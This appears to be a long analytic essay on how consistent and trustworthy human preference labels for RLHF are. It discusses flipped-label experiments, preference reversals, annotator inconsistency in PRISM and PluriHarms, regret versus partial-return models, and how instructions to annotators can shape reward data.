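The gap shrinks steadily, but reply A stays ahead until half of the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead, so it barely changes as the gap shrinks.

With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model also reversed its ranking of about 11% of the test pairs. This is more serious than a smaller gap, which isn't necessarily harmful, because the model would still rank replies in the same order if every score shrank by the same proportion. Again, the accuracy figure showed little of this, because roughly six pairs in every hundred went from right to wrong while five went from wrong to right.

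To see whether this affected the replies a user would get, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and rescored the selected replies with the model trained on unflipped labels. The more labels were wrong, the less the selected replies improved on a random reply, and at 50% they were no better. By then the reward model was partly ranking replies by length. The score it gave its top reply still rose with the number of replies, which Wu calls an "illusion of optimization". The highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of 32 even if the scores are meaningless, so developers can't take such a rise as evidence that the replies are getting better.

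Which labels were wrong also mattered. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed 40% of its rankings, almost as many as the 44% it reversed when a random half of all labels were flipped. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed only 23%. This is surprising, because mistakes about close calls seem the least serious.

Wu's explanation is that the model learns most from close calls. In training, each pair changes the model in proportion to the probability the model gives to the rejected answer. If the model already gives the preferred answer 95%, the pair changes it little, whereas a pair at 50% changes it much more. Flipping the labels on all the close calls therefore makes the most informative pairs consistently wrong. This can't be the full explanation, because by the same formula a flipped clear case should change the model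 even more. Perhaps the many correct labels on similar pairs outweigh those mistakes, while close calls depend on finer distinctions that the model can learn from few other pairs.

Real annotators are unlikely to pick the wrong reply in every close comparison. If they have no preference, they will choose each reply about half the time, which is closer to flipping labels at random. The human study also doesn't measure how many labels are wrong in practice, since 91% is the share of deliberate swaps that people didn't report.

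Software errors are a more realistic source of flipped labels. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of rated replies. Nobody found the bug until months after the release, and correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples. If a developer checked for such a bug by showing annotators their recorded choices, most would say the flipped ones were right and explain why, judging by the fifty annotators.

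## Rating the same AI answer twice

Wu's annotators judged each pair of chatbot replies only once, so nobody knows how many would have chosen differently a day later or if asked another way. Psychologists ran into this problem early when studying gambles, where it is easy to work out which answers are consistent.

### Two bets worth the same

Suppose one bet has a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar. Another has a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars. On average, the safe bet would pay 3.95 dollars per play (0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1) and the long shot 3.94 (0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2).

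Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 male students choose between the bets in pairs like this one. About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. The opposite pattern, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never showed it.

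Indifference doesn't explain this. The students marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and when they chose the safe bet, they preferred it just as strongly whether or not they later reversed. In a further experiment, 14 students played for real money. They made each choice and set each price three times, and in the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. They still asked more for the long shot 56% of the time after choosing the safe bet, but asked more for the safe bet only 11% of the time after choosing the long shot.

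Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, usually not far enough. Choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so people give more weight to the chances of winning. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a later study that supports this, in which some of the prizes were not money but, for example, a dinner for two or a week of free movies. Such prizes are harder to use as a starting point for a dollar price, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

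In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, the gamblers chose the safe bet and the long shot about equally often, but 88% priced the long shot higher. Among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher, so a gambler's choice was almost no help in predicting which bet they would price higher.

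This pattern can cost a person money. Someone might prefer the safe bet but value it at 4 dollars and the long shot at 7. A dealer could sell him the long shot for 7 dollars, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 4. He would be 3 dollars poorer without having played either bet.

Economists were sceptical. Two of them listed thirteen possible flaws in the experiments but found that the reversals persisted. The reversals disappeared only in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People in those markets may have learned what they wanted, or just learned to give consistent answers.

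### Preferences that people build

Most theories of rational choice assume that a person's preference doesn't depend on how someone asks for it or how someone describes the options. The bets violate the first assumption, and framing effects violate the second. For example, people choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when they hear "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

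Slovic thinks people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that the method of asking affects which considerations they use and how much weight each one gets. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic's explanation accounts for the difference between the gambler's price and choice without assuming that one shows what the gambler really wants and the other is a mistake.

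The joke goes further than the evidence, because an umpire could call a pitch anything he liked, while the gamblers had definite attitudes before anyone asked. They wanted to win money, disliked losing it, and would all have taken 4 dollars over 1. They seem to have lacked a settled exchange rate between a better chance and a bigger prize, and the researchers had picked bets so evenly matched that the answer depended on that rate. Simon (2008) mentions a more fitting comparison, that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology. An architect makes something new but has to work with the site and the materials.

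A non-attitude is different, because the person has no materials to build a preference from. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several issues, people's answers to a question had little to do with the answers they had given months earlier. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can change a lot when "I don't know" is an option. Low stability alone doesn't prove that an opinion was missing, because some of Converse's respondents may have changed their minds for good reasons in between, or read a vague question in two ways.

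### One annotator, two scores

To find out whether people who rate AI answers have the same trouble, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public collections of ratings for people who had scored the same thing twice. For one collection, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with AI models about subjects of their choice. Up to four models answered each person's opening message. The person rated each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each turn.

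In the other collection, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts, or requests someone might send to an AI system, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

Neither project deliberately repeated questions, so Ghafouri's team searched for near-repeats. They used software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists, and picked out pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, since smaller gaps could be ordinary variation. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

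However, an appendix gives the median PRISM annotator's inconsistency rate as 56.4%. Both figures can be right because they seem to come from different pools of pairs. The median apparently comes from 43,933 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. PRISM's design suggests that most of these pairs are different answers to the same opening message. Four answers to one message make six pairs with an identical prompt, so the 8,011 conversations would produce up to 48,066 such pairs. If these make up most of the pool, most of the "inconsistent" annotators were rating a good answer above a bad one, as Kirk's team had asked them to. This would also explain why the rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts have to be roughly similar or identical. If people were failing to repeat their own ratings, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike.

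The 19.9% figure is better but has a milder version of the same problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same answer, and only 44 of those were real repeats, in which the answer also came from the same model. The two scores in those 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One person typed "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

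No single attitude toward that greeting seems to justify all three scores, but the setting may explain some of the difference. The whole task took about 70 minutes on average, so the occasions were probably much closer together than Converse's, and the greeting may have appeared beside better or worse alternatives each time. A score of exactly 50 also appears in four of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print. If the slider started in the middle, some people may have left it there, and those scores would reflect its starting position more than their opinions.

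### Two ways to ask about a reactor

Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so the comparison is between ratings of differently worded prompts. Ghafouri's team judged that three of the seven similar pairs made the same request in different words.

| Subject of the pair | Average harm score, wording A | Average harm score, wording B | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
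| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

In the reactor pair, wording A is a question about how to override the boron controls while ignoring alarms, and wording B is a request for a plan to maximize power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator gave A the maximum score of 100 and B a 0.

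A zero for B is very hard to defend. Still, the 15-point difference between the averages suggests that something in the wording moved people in the same direction, which pure noise would not do. This could be a framing effect, with "ignoring alarms" sounding scarier than its technical equivalent. Or people may have seen a real difference, since a plant operator might legitimately want to maximize power. To create their prompts, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two from each set. Two prompts that look like paraphrases may therefore have come from the same set, in which case the model wrote them to differ in harmfulness.

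The app pair is better evidence of instability. Its average scores are nearly equal, so neither wording was generally more alarming. But more than a fifth of the annotators changed their score by over 30 points, some up and some down. In the four pairs where one prompt was supposed to be worse, 8% of ratings were more than 15 points in the wrong direction. One person gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

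Inattention may explain some of this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that these annotators had passed attention checks and rated the clear-cut prompts sensibly. That makes general carelessness unlikely, though a usually careful annotator can still misread two prompts out of 150.

Repeats planned in advance are more informative. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They were fairly consistent on pairs where they had originally called one answer "much better", but so inconsistent on "slightly better" pairs that the researchers excluded those when testing their models.

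*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) seems to be a weak counterexample. Its annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point, but one point on that scale is equivalent to 25 points on a 100-point scale, which exceeds the 15-point limit. People may also find it easier to judge whether two texts are alike than which one they prefer.

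Something like a preference reversal can also happen with AI answers. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), researchers collected scores from 1 to 7 for answers shown one at a time and for answers shown in pairs, then determined which answer was preferred under each method. The two methods gave different results for 58% of 500 comparisons, though some of these differences may have been ties under one method and not the other. The researchers offer an explanation similar to Slovic's, that seeing two answers together draws attention to different qualities than seeing one alone.

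### Who decides what is harmful

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistency doesn't average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. The paper also reports that removing the inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

To get the verdicts, the researchers simulated many panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the consistent half disagreed with panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%), and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11 prompts. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them. If so, it overstates the effect of removing only the inconsistent annotators.

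Even 17 is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would change after removing a random half. Some probably would, because Li and colleagues deliberately took 64% of their prompts from the middle three of their eleven levels of harm, where a few votes can decide the verdict.

The more serious difficulty is that "inconsistent" here describes a person's scores across different prompts on the same theme, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided how much each person's scores varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent, and a ratio near 1 means the themes made no difference.

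One annotator might give every question about hacking a score between 90 and 100, while another gives 10 to a student's question and 95 to a thief's. If both annotators' scores vary more widely on other subjects, the first has the lower ratio and looks more consistent. But the second may have the more coherent view, since the prompts on each subject range from harmless to dangerous by design. This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators were harsher, because the scores of someone who condemns nearly everything on a subject have little room to vary. The 13-point gap is real, but it doesn't show that permissive annotators lack stable views. Removing them might just remove the people who draw finer distinctions. Ghafouri's team acknowledges that it hasn't shown that removing them makes a reward model better.

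### Who gets the kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues planned from the start to repeat questions. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts, such as the patient's number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and past violent crimes. A session had 60 choices, and six of the cases came up twice in every session, with the facts and the patients in a different order each time to make the repeats harder to recognize. The results cover 404 people who completed between three and five sessions, with up to three days between sessions.

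On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were steadiest when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient. Someone answering by coin toss would depart from their usual answer about 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten repeats. This is below 50% because whichever answer came up more often counts as the usual one. The highest observed rate, 20%, is therefore more than half the rate expected by chance, which is a lot for a question about who should live, but still clearly better than chance.

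People who took longer tended to make slightly less stable judgments, as did those who weighed more of the facts, so rushing wasn't the main cause of the instability. This is roughly what we would expect if people were constructing an answer to a hard question, since each extra consideration is one more thing they might weigh differently next time.

The researchers also tested whether the way people decided had changed overall. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact, then checked how often the models from two sessions would pick the same patient. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but only slightly (a correlation of −0.12). Any model fitted to 60 answers will be imprecise, so some disagreement would appear even if nobody had changed, but that imprecision shouldn't grow with the number of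 days between sessions.

The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures: 147 were stable in both their answers and their models, 153 were unstable in both, and the remaining 104 were stable in only one. Models trained to predict an individual's choices were wrong more often for people unstable in both than for people stable in both. With one method, the difference was 16 percentage points. For the unstable group, a model trained on an early session also usually became less accurate over later sessions.

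Many people whose answers were stable relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. The participants may have got tired and fallen back on a shortcut, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier, more careful choices. Or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers want to collect people's reasons as well. That seems sensible, though the poster experiment suggests that having to give reasons could itself change the answers.

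### Forty-four cases in four categories

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four categories for annotators' responses. A non-attitude carries no information about what the person values, a constructed preference carries weak information, and a genuine preference carries the most, even if the person hasn't fully settled it. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing scale. They sorted the 44 PRISM repeats into these categories.

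| What the person had rated | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual answers | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Contested values | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks, such as writing a story | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers treat this very neat pattern as evidence that the categories capture something real, but the table mostly shows how they sorted the cases. They assigned the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about content of that kind. They decided that nobody could about a greeting, so they classed an inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. They say the content didn't settle the category automatically, but it clearly had a large influence.

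The scores don't separate the categories either. The two ratings differed by an average of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. One annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and Ghafouri's team called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive. Another gave 63 and 85 to an answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the team classified this as the only genuine preference. It is difficult to see why the second person's view is more genuine than the first's. The team concedes that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical to an observer.

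An experiment could separate constructed views from non-attitudes better than sorting by content. If people construct their view of the Kanye answer from whatever comes to mind, then reminding some of them how annoying evasive politicians are should lower their scores, and reminding others that chatbots shouldn't take sides should raise them. The reminders shouldn't shift the scores of people with a non-attitude, which should scatter about as widely as before. An obliging person might follow the hint without caring about either point, so the researchers would also need to check whether the reminder affected related answers. The same test might show that some people do have views about greetings, since a person could find "Hi there!" friendly in one mood and robotic in another.

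### Is a new preference worth less?

It is also questionable whether a constructed preference should rank below a genuine one. Owen decided that he preferred the train only when the conference organizer asked, but the preference was fully his. He wanted to finish his slides on the way, he would have defended his choice, and he would have been annoyed to receive a plane ticket. If people can form a desire by deciding, as Moran and Hampshire hold, the desire is no less their own because it is new. An old preference isn't necessarily authentic either, since someone may have picked up a lifelong taste from an advertisement.

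Ghafouri and colleagues could answer that their ranking is about evidence, not ownership. They allow that a constructed response may be "real in the moment", but worry that it won't carry over to other situations. This is a fair concern for anyone training an AI system on Owen's answer, because his preference depends on the train having tables. But if that is the concern, reserving the word "genuine" for the other category is misleading. "Portable" and "local" would be more accurate, and would make it clear that a developer who only needs to know what people want in a particular situation has no reason to discount local preferences.

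This defense has limits. A person who would choose one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday, with no new information and no memory of having changed, can't easily claim both choices as considered judgments. It would be useful to show such people both of their answers and ask which they now accept, and why. If they can explain what they overlooked on Monday, Thursday's preference seems a better guide to what they value, even though it is newer. If they can't, neither choice deserves much weight. This check would still be another elicitation, and some people would probably invent an explanation for whichever answer they picked, as people did in the card-trick experiments.

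### Would a better noise model be enough?

An engineer might accept most of this and still see no need for a theory of preferences, because every measurement is noisy and a reward model already allows for noise. If annotators tend to prefer whichever reply they see first, the model can account for that bias too.

Averaging the reward gaps from both orders can remove a simple order bias. Suppose annotators choose reply A 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these rates to reward gaps of 1.39 and 0. If coming first raises a reply's advantage by a fixed amount and coming second lowers it by the same amount, the gap without the bias is the average of the two, about 0.69. A developer who always showed A first would have inferred a gap twice as large.

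Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this approach, but say that someone has to know which effects of wording and order to include, and that behavioral research can help identify them. They also argue that models of this kind don't distinguish a weak preference from no preference.

The distinction often doesn't matter if the model predicts choices equally well, but it can matter for personalization. Suppose 500 of a thousand annotators firmly prefer A and the other 500 firmly prefer B. The votes would split evenly, just as they would if all thousand had tossed a coin. A developer could give each group of users the kind of reply it wants in the first case, but would have no preferences to personalize for in the second. With only one vote per person, no noise model can distinguish the two cases, because the data are the same.

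A second vote from each person would separate them easily. Firm annotators would repeat their choice nearly every time and coin-tossers only half the time. Weak preferences are harder to detect. If someone chooses A with probability *p* on each occasion, the chance that two of their choices match is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Someone who picks A 75% of the time would give the same answer twice 62.5% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from someone with no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20, chance alone would typically move the measured agreement rate by about 11 percentage points, so a developer could tell annotators who choose at random from those with firm preferences, but couldn't reliably tell a weak preference from none. Detecting a weak preference would take roughly 64 repeats.

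Having annotators rate some items twice is cheap. In the paper's example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, which costs 5,000 dollars. Repeating 5% of the items adds 250 dollars and gives 100 repeats per person. The paper suggests leaving at least 20 other items between the two ratings so that people don't rely on memory of their first answer, and collecting the second rating in a separate session where possible.

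An annotator could pass the test without answering the intended question. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", they could choose different replies to Marta, and each could make the same choice every time. Their disagreement would look like a difference in values, even though they had only understood the word differently.

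## Changing the question put to annotators

When annotators disagree about what "helpful" means, a developer can tell them what to look for. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, propose something similar because every RLHF algorithm relies on an assumption about how people choose. Other researchers have tried to make that assumption more accurate, while this team tried to get people to choose the way the algorithm assumes.

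The assumption matters most when people compare parts of a task rather than finished results. A short clip of a robot can look good because of what happens in it or because of where the robot ends up.

### Points now or points later

Suppose a robot can collect at most 10 points from where it starts. On path A, it collects 2 points and ends up where there are none left to collect. On path B, it collects none but reaches a place from which it can still collect 10.

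Most algorithms assume that people go by partial return, the total reward collected along the path. If *R* is that total, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Path A has a partial return of 2 and path B of 0, so the formula predicts that 88% of people will choose A.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggested that people go by regret instead, which is how far a path falls short of the best possible one. If *V* is the most reward the robot could still collect from a given place, then

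$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (R + V_{\text{end}})$$

The regret of path A is 10 − (2 + 0) = 8, and the regret of path B is 10 − (0 + 10) = 0. Less regret is better, so the two paths swap places in the formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_B-\text{regret}_A)}}$$

This predicts that only about one person in 3,000 will choose A.

Most people would surely choose B. An algorithm that assumed partial return would then assign more reward to path B than to path A, although B contained none. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of mistake, in which the algorithm learns how good each move is compared with the best available move and treats that as the reward. The mistake isn't always harmful, because a robot that follows that score may still choose good moves.

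Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned a simple driving game. After some adjustment, the regret model assigned a typical probability of about 57% to the choices people made, compared with 54% for the partial return model and 50% for guessing. The advantage is small, but the team deliberately designed the game so that the best route was hard to see, which makes regret hard to judge.

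One reason partial return remains popular is that it is much easier to compute than regret, which requires an algorithm to work out the best possible play under each set of rewards it considers. Developers therefore have a reason to want people to judge by partial return, even if people don't naturally do so.

For most chatbot training, the choice between the models makes no difference. If two complete replies answer the same prompt and the task ends there, there is no future reward to count, so both models make the same prediction. The choice would matter for AI agents that work through long tasks. One agent might have half a program running because it took a shortcut it will later have to undo, while another has no working code yet but has found the bug.

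### Three ways to influence a choice

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a version of the same game. A delivery van moves around a grid, losing a point or two with each move and gaining a point for each coin. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, and hitting a sheep loses 50 points and ends the game. Participants learned the rules by playing, then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

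In the first experiment, some participants saw each path's partial return and others saw its regret, with no instruction to use it. This was only a proof of concept, because calculating either figure requires knowing the rewards that RLHF is meant to learn.

The second experiment taught people to work out one of the two quantities themselves. They practiced on twelve pairs with feedback, and the instructions warned them against the other way of judging. Those learning partial return, for instance, were told not to pick a path because the van looked likely to score more later. In a follow-up, people had the same training and then judged paths in a different game, about a spaceship.

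The third experiment changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage answers based on partial return, and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage answers based on regret. They chose these wordings by voting among themselves.

The table shows how often people's choices agreed with the model the team was trying to get them to follow.

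| Intervention | Target | People per group (intervention, control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Partial return | 39, 42 | 49% | 75% |
| Showing the figures | Regret | 43, 42 | 56% | 76% |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 54% | 76% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 69% | 75% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60% | 86% |
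| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 73% | 73% |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 55% | 65% |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | 70% | 69% |

Showing the figures had a large effect in both directions, and so did training people to use partial return. Rewording the question had a smaller effect on partial return and no significant effect on regret. For regret, agreement fell by about a point, although the paper's summary lists the result as a trend in the expected direction.

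The team also tried rewording the question in a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random place. When chance is involved, a bad decision can have a good result, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. Under the regret model, buying the ticket is still a mistake, while a third model, change in expected return, also includes the luck. Neither new question made people's choices fit its intended model significantly better. The team meant "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage choices that fit the third model, but it made them fit the regret model better.

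Training people in regret didn't carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired people out. The regret-trained participants did find it harder to focus than the partial-return group, but their average rating was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"). A simpler explanation, which the team also mentions, is that the control group already agreed with the regret model 73% of the time, leaving less room for improvement.

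The results of the smaller experiments are less certain than their statistics suggest. In the wording experiment, the tests treated more than 400 choices per group as independent, although they came from only nine people. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The large shifts toward partial return are probably real despite these problems, but the ten-point effect of rewording might not be.

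### Cleaner answers, better rewards?

Making people fit the model is meant to help learn better rewards from their choices. To test whether it did, the team estimated the rewards from each group's choices, had a simulated van drive as well as possible under those rewards, and scored its driving by the game's real rules. It counted the driving as near-optimal if the score was at least 90% of the way from that of random driving to that of perfect driving.

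Showing people the figures led to near-optimal driving more often than in the control group with either model, except on the largest batches of data, where the partial-return group only matched the control group. Training people in regret also helped, but training them in partial return gave comparatively poor results in the original game, even though their choices fitted the model much better than the control group's did.

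The problem comes from the partial return model itself. Suppose the van loses 1 point per move, so it should reach its destination quickly. Now add 2 points to every move. The total for any three-move path rises by 6 points, so the difference between two such paths and the predicted choice between them stay the same. But the van now gains a point per move, so it scores highest by driving around forever. The algorithm can't distinguish these two scoring systems from comparisons between paths of equal length. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early, the results improved. Even annotators who followed their instructions perfectly would therefore have needed the right pairs to judge.

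In the original game, both new questions also led to near-optimal driving more often. This is puzzling for the regret question, which hadn't made people's choices fit the regret model noticeably better. The same thing happened when people trained in regret moved on to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged these improvements from graphs without a statistical test, so some of them may be due to chance.

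### Leaving people's values alone

The team says it aims to change how people use the values behind their judgments (their reward function) to choose between paths, not the values themselves. If so, the interventions produce only a response effect.

In the game, this is plausible because the rules set what a coin is worth, participants learned them before making any choices, and few people have strong feelings about imaginary coins. The team also considered whether its interventions had simply taught people the rules better. If so, the better-taught group's choices should have fitted both models best, but they didn't.

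Better evidence comes from a questionnaire after the training. The team asked people how often they had agreed that the path their training favored was the better one, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Many people had evidently applied the partial-return rule without believing that it picked the better path, which suggests that training had not changed their own view.

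But it also makes "preferences" an odd word for their answers. During the main task, the team asked these participants "which path has the highest score so far?" instead of which path they preferred. People can work out the correct answer to that question without preferring anything. The team could have tested its claim more directly by asking trained participants at the end which path they preferred. If they had gone back to choosing as the control group did, the training would have changed their answers but not their preferences.

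The claim is much harder to interpret for helpfulness or harm. Suppose developers ask annotators which reply to Marta would make her feel better tonight, and then which would leave her better placed to decide about the job. For the first question, annotators might choose the reply that tells her there is nothing wrong with wanting security, and for the second, the reply that asks whether she is afraid. The two questions seem to differ as partial return and regret do, but in the game the same point values settle both, because the rules determine how much the van can still earn from any place on the grid. No rule defines what it would mean for Marta's decision to go well, so annotators have to supply part of the standard themselves.

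Annotators may already have firm views on both questions. If they think the first reply is more comforting and the second more useful, they can honestly choose a different reply under each wording. But a reward model gives each reply a single number, so someone has to decide how much comfort counts against usefulness. If annotators are like the gamblers, who had no settled view of how much a better chance was worth against a bigger prize, then they have no fixed values on this tradeoff for the developer to preserve.

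If developers tell annotators to count only physical injury as harm, the annotators will label a humiliating reply harmless. They may still think humiliation is harmful, so the instruction needn't have changed their values, but the reward model is trained only on their labels.

An instruction could also change annotators' own views over time. Participants in the van game followed their instructions for 50 choices, but a professional annotator might follow one for months and have to justify each choice. Justifying choices could change the annotator's preferences, as it seems to have done with the posters. The van study did not test for this effect, which would have been hard to detect in a game with fixed points.

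### What people think the car can do

People's answers can also change because they learn something, or think they have. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but an annotator who expects it to make mistakes should prefer the inland road.

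To test whether such expectations matter, the team showed one group of people a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the law and overtaking safely. A second group saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with faster driving in one clip and more cautious driving in the other. After excluding people who failed attention checks and evening out the groups, the team had 46 people in each.

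People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people said they were extremely confident about, so it doesn't show what happens when they are less sure.

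The obvious interpretation is that everyone wanted the car to be both quick and safe, and the videos changed their beliefs about how quickly it could safely go. Such preferences are judgment-sensitive in Moran's sense, like Owen's preference for a train with tables. People's written comments support this interpretation, since those who had seen the crashes thought less of the car's abilities. But watching crashes might also make people care more about safety, whatever they think of this car, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

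Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should judge with the trained system's real abilities in mind, even if it will never be perfect. They simulated an agent that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and varied both how often it moved at random and how often the simulated annotators thought it did. When the agent made no random moves, it scored 7.9 on average if the annotators knew this, but 3.5 if they thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it scored −7.4 with annotators who knew this and −8.5 with annotators who expected no random moves. The latter group's choices had taught it to walk too close to the cliff. But an agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored highest with annotators who thought it never moved at random.

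The team recommends telling annotators about a system's known limits, or showing them how it currently behaves. This influence is easy to defend because it gives people accurate information and lets them decide how much they value speed.

### Whose standard is it?

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes developers giving annotators intricate instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases, followed by several weeks of calibration in which the buyer may have to discard much of the data. Lambert also says that the effects of small interface changes are not well studied. So developers shape annotators' answers a great deal without knowing much about what each change does.

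There are still good reasons to give detailed instructions. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that annotators asked to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment, so their answers end up addressing different questions. Even the plain question in the van game wasn't neutral between the two models, since people mostly chose as the regret model predicts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that even a perfect description of how people choose might be too difficult for an algorithm to use, in which case it could be better to have people choose in a simpler way.

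The objection is that when annotators agree, it can be hard to see where their standard came from. Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 of 1,000 untrained annotators prefer the reply that tells Marta there is nothing wrong with wanting security. The company then teaches its annotators that a helpful reply moves the user toward a decision, and 900 of 1,000 choose the reply that asks whether she is afraid. The inferred reward gap changes from about 0.4 in favor of the first reply to about 2.2 in favor of the second. By the usual measures the data has improved, because the annotators agree more. But if the company reports that 90% of people prefer the second reply, it is presenting its own definition of helpfulness as a finding about the public.

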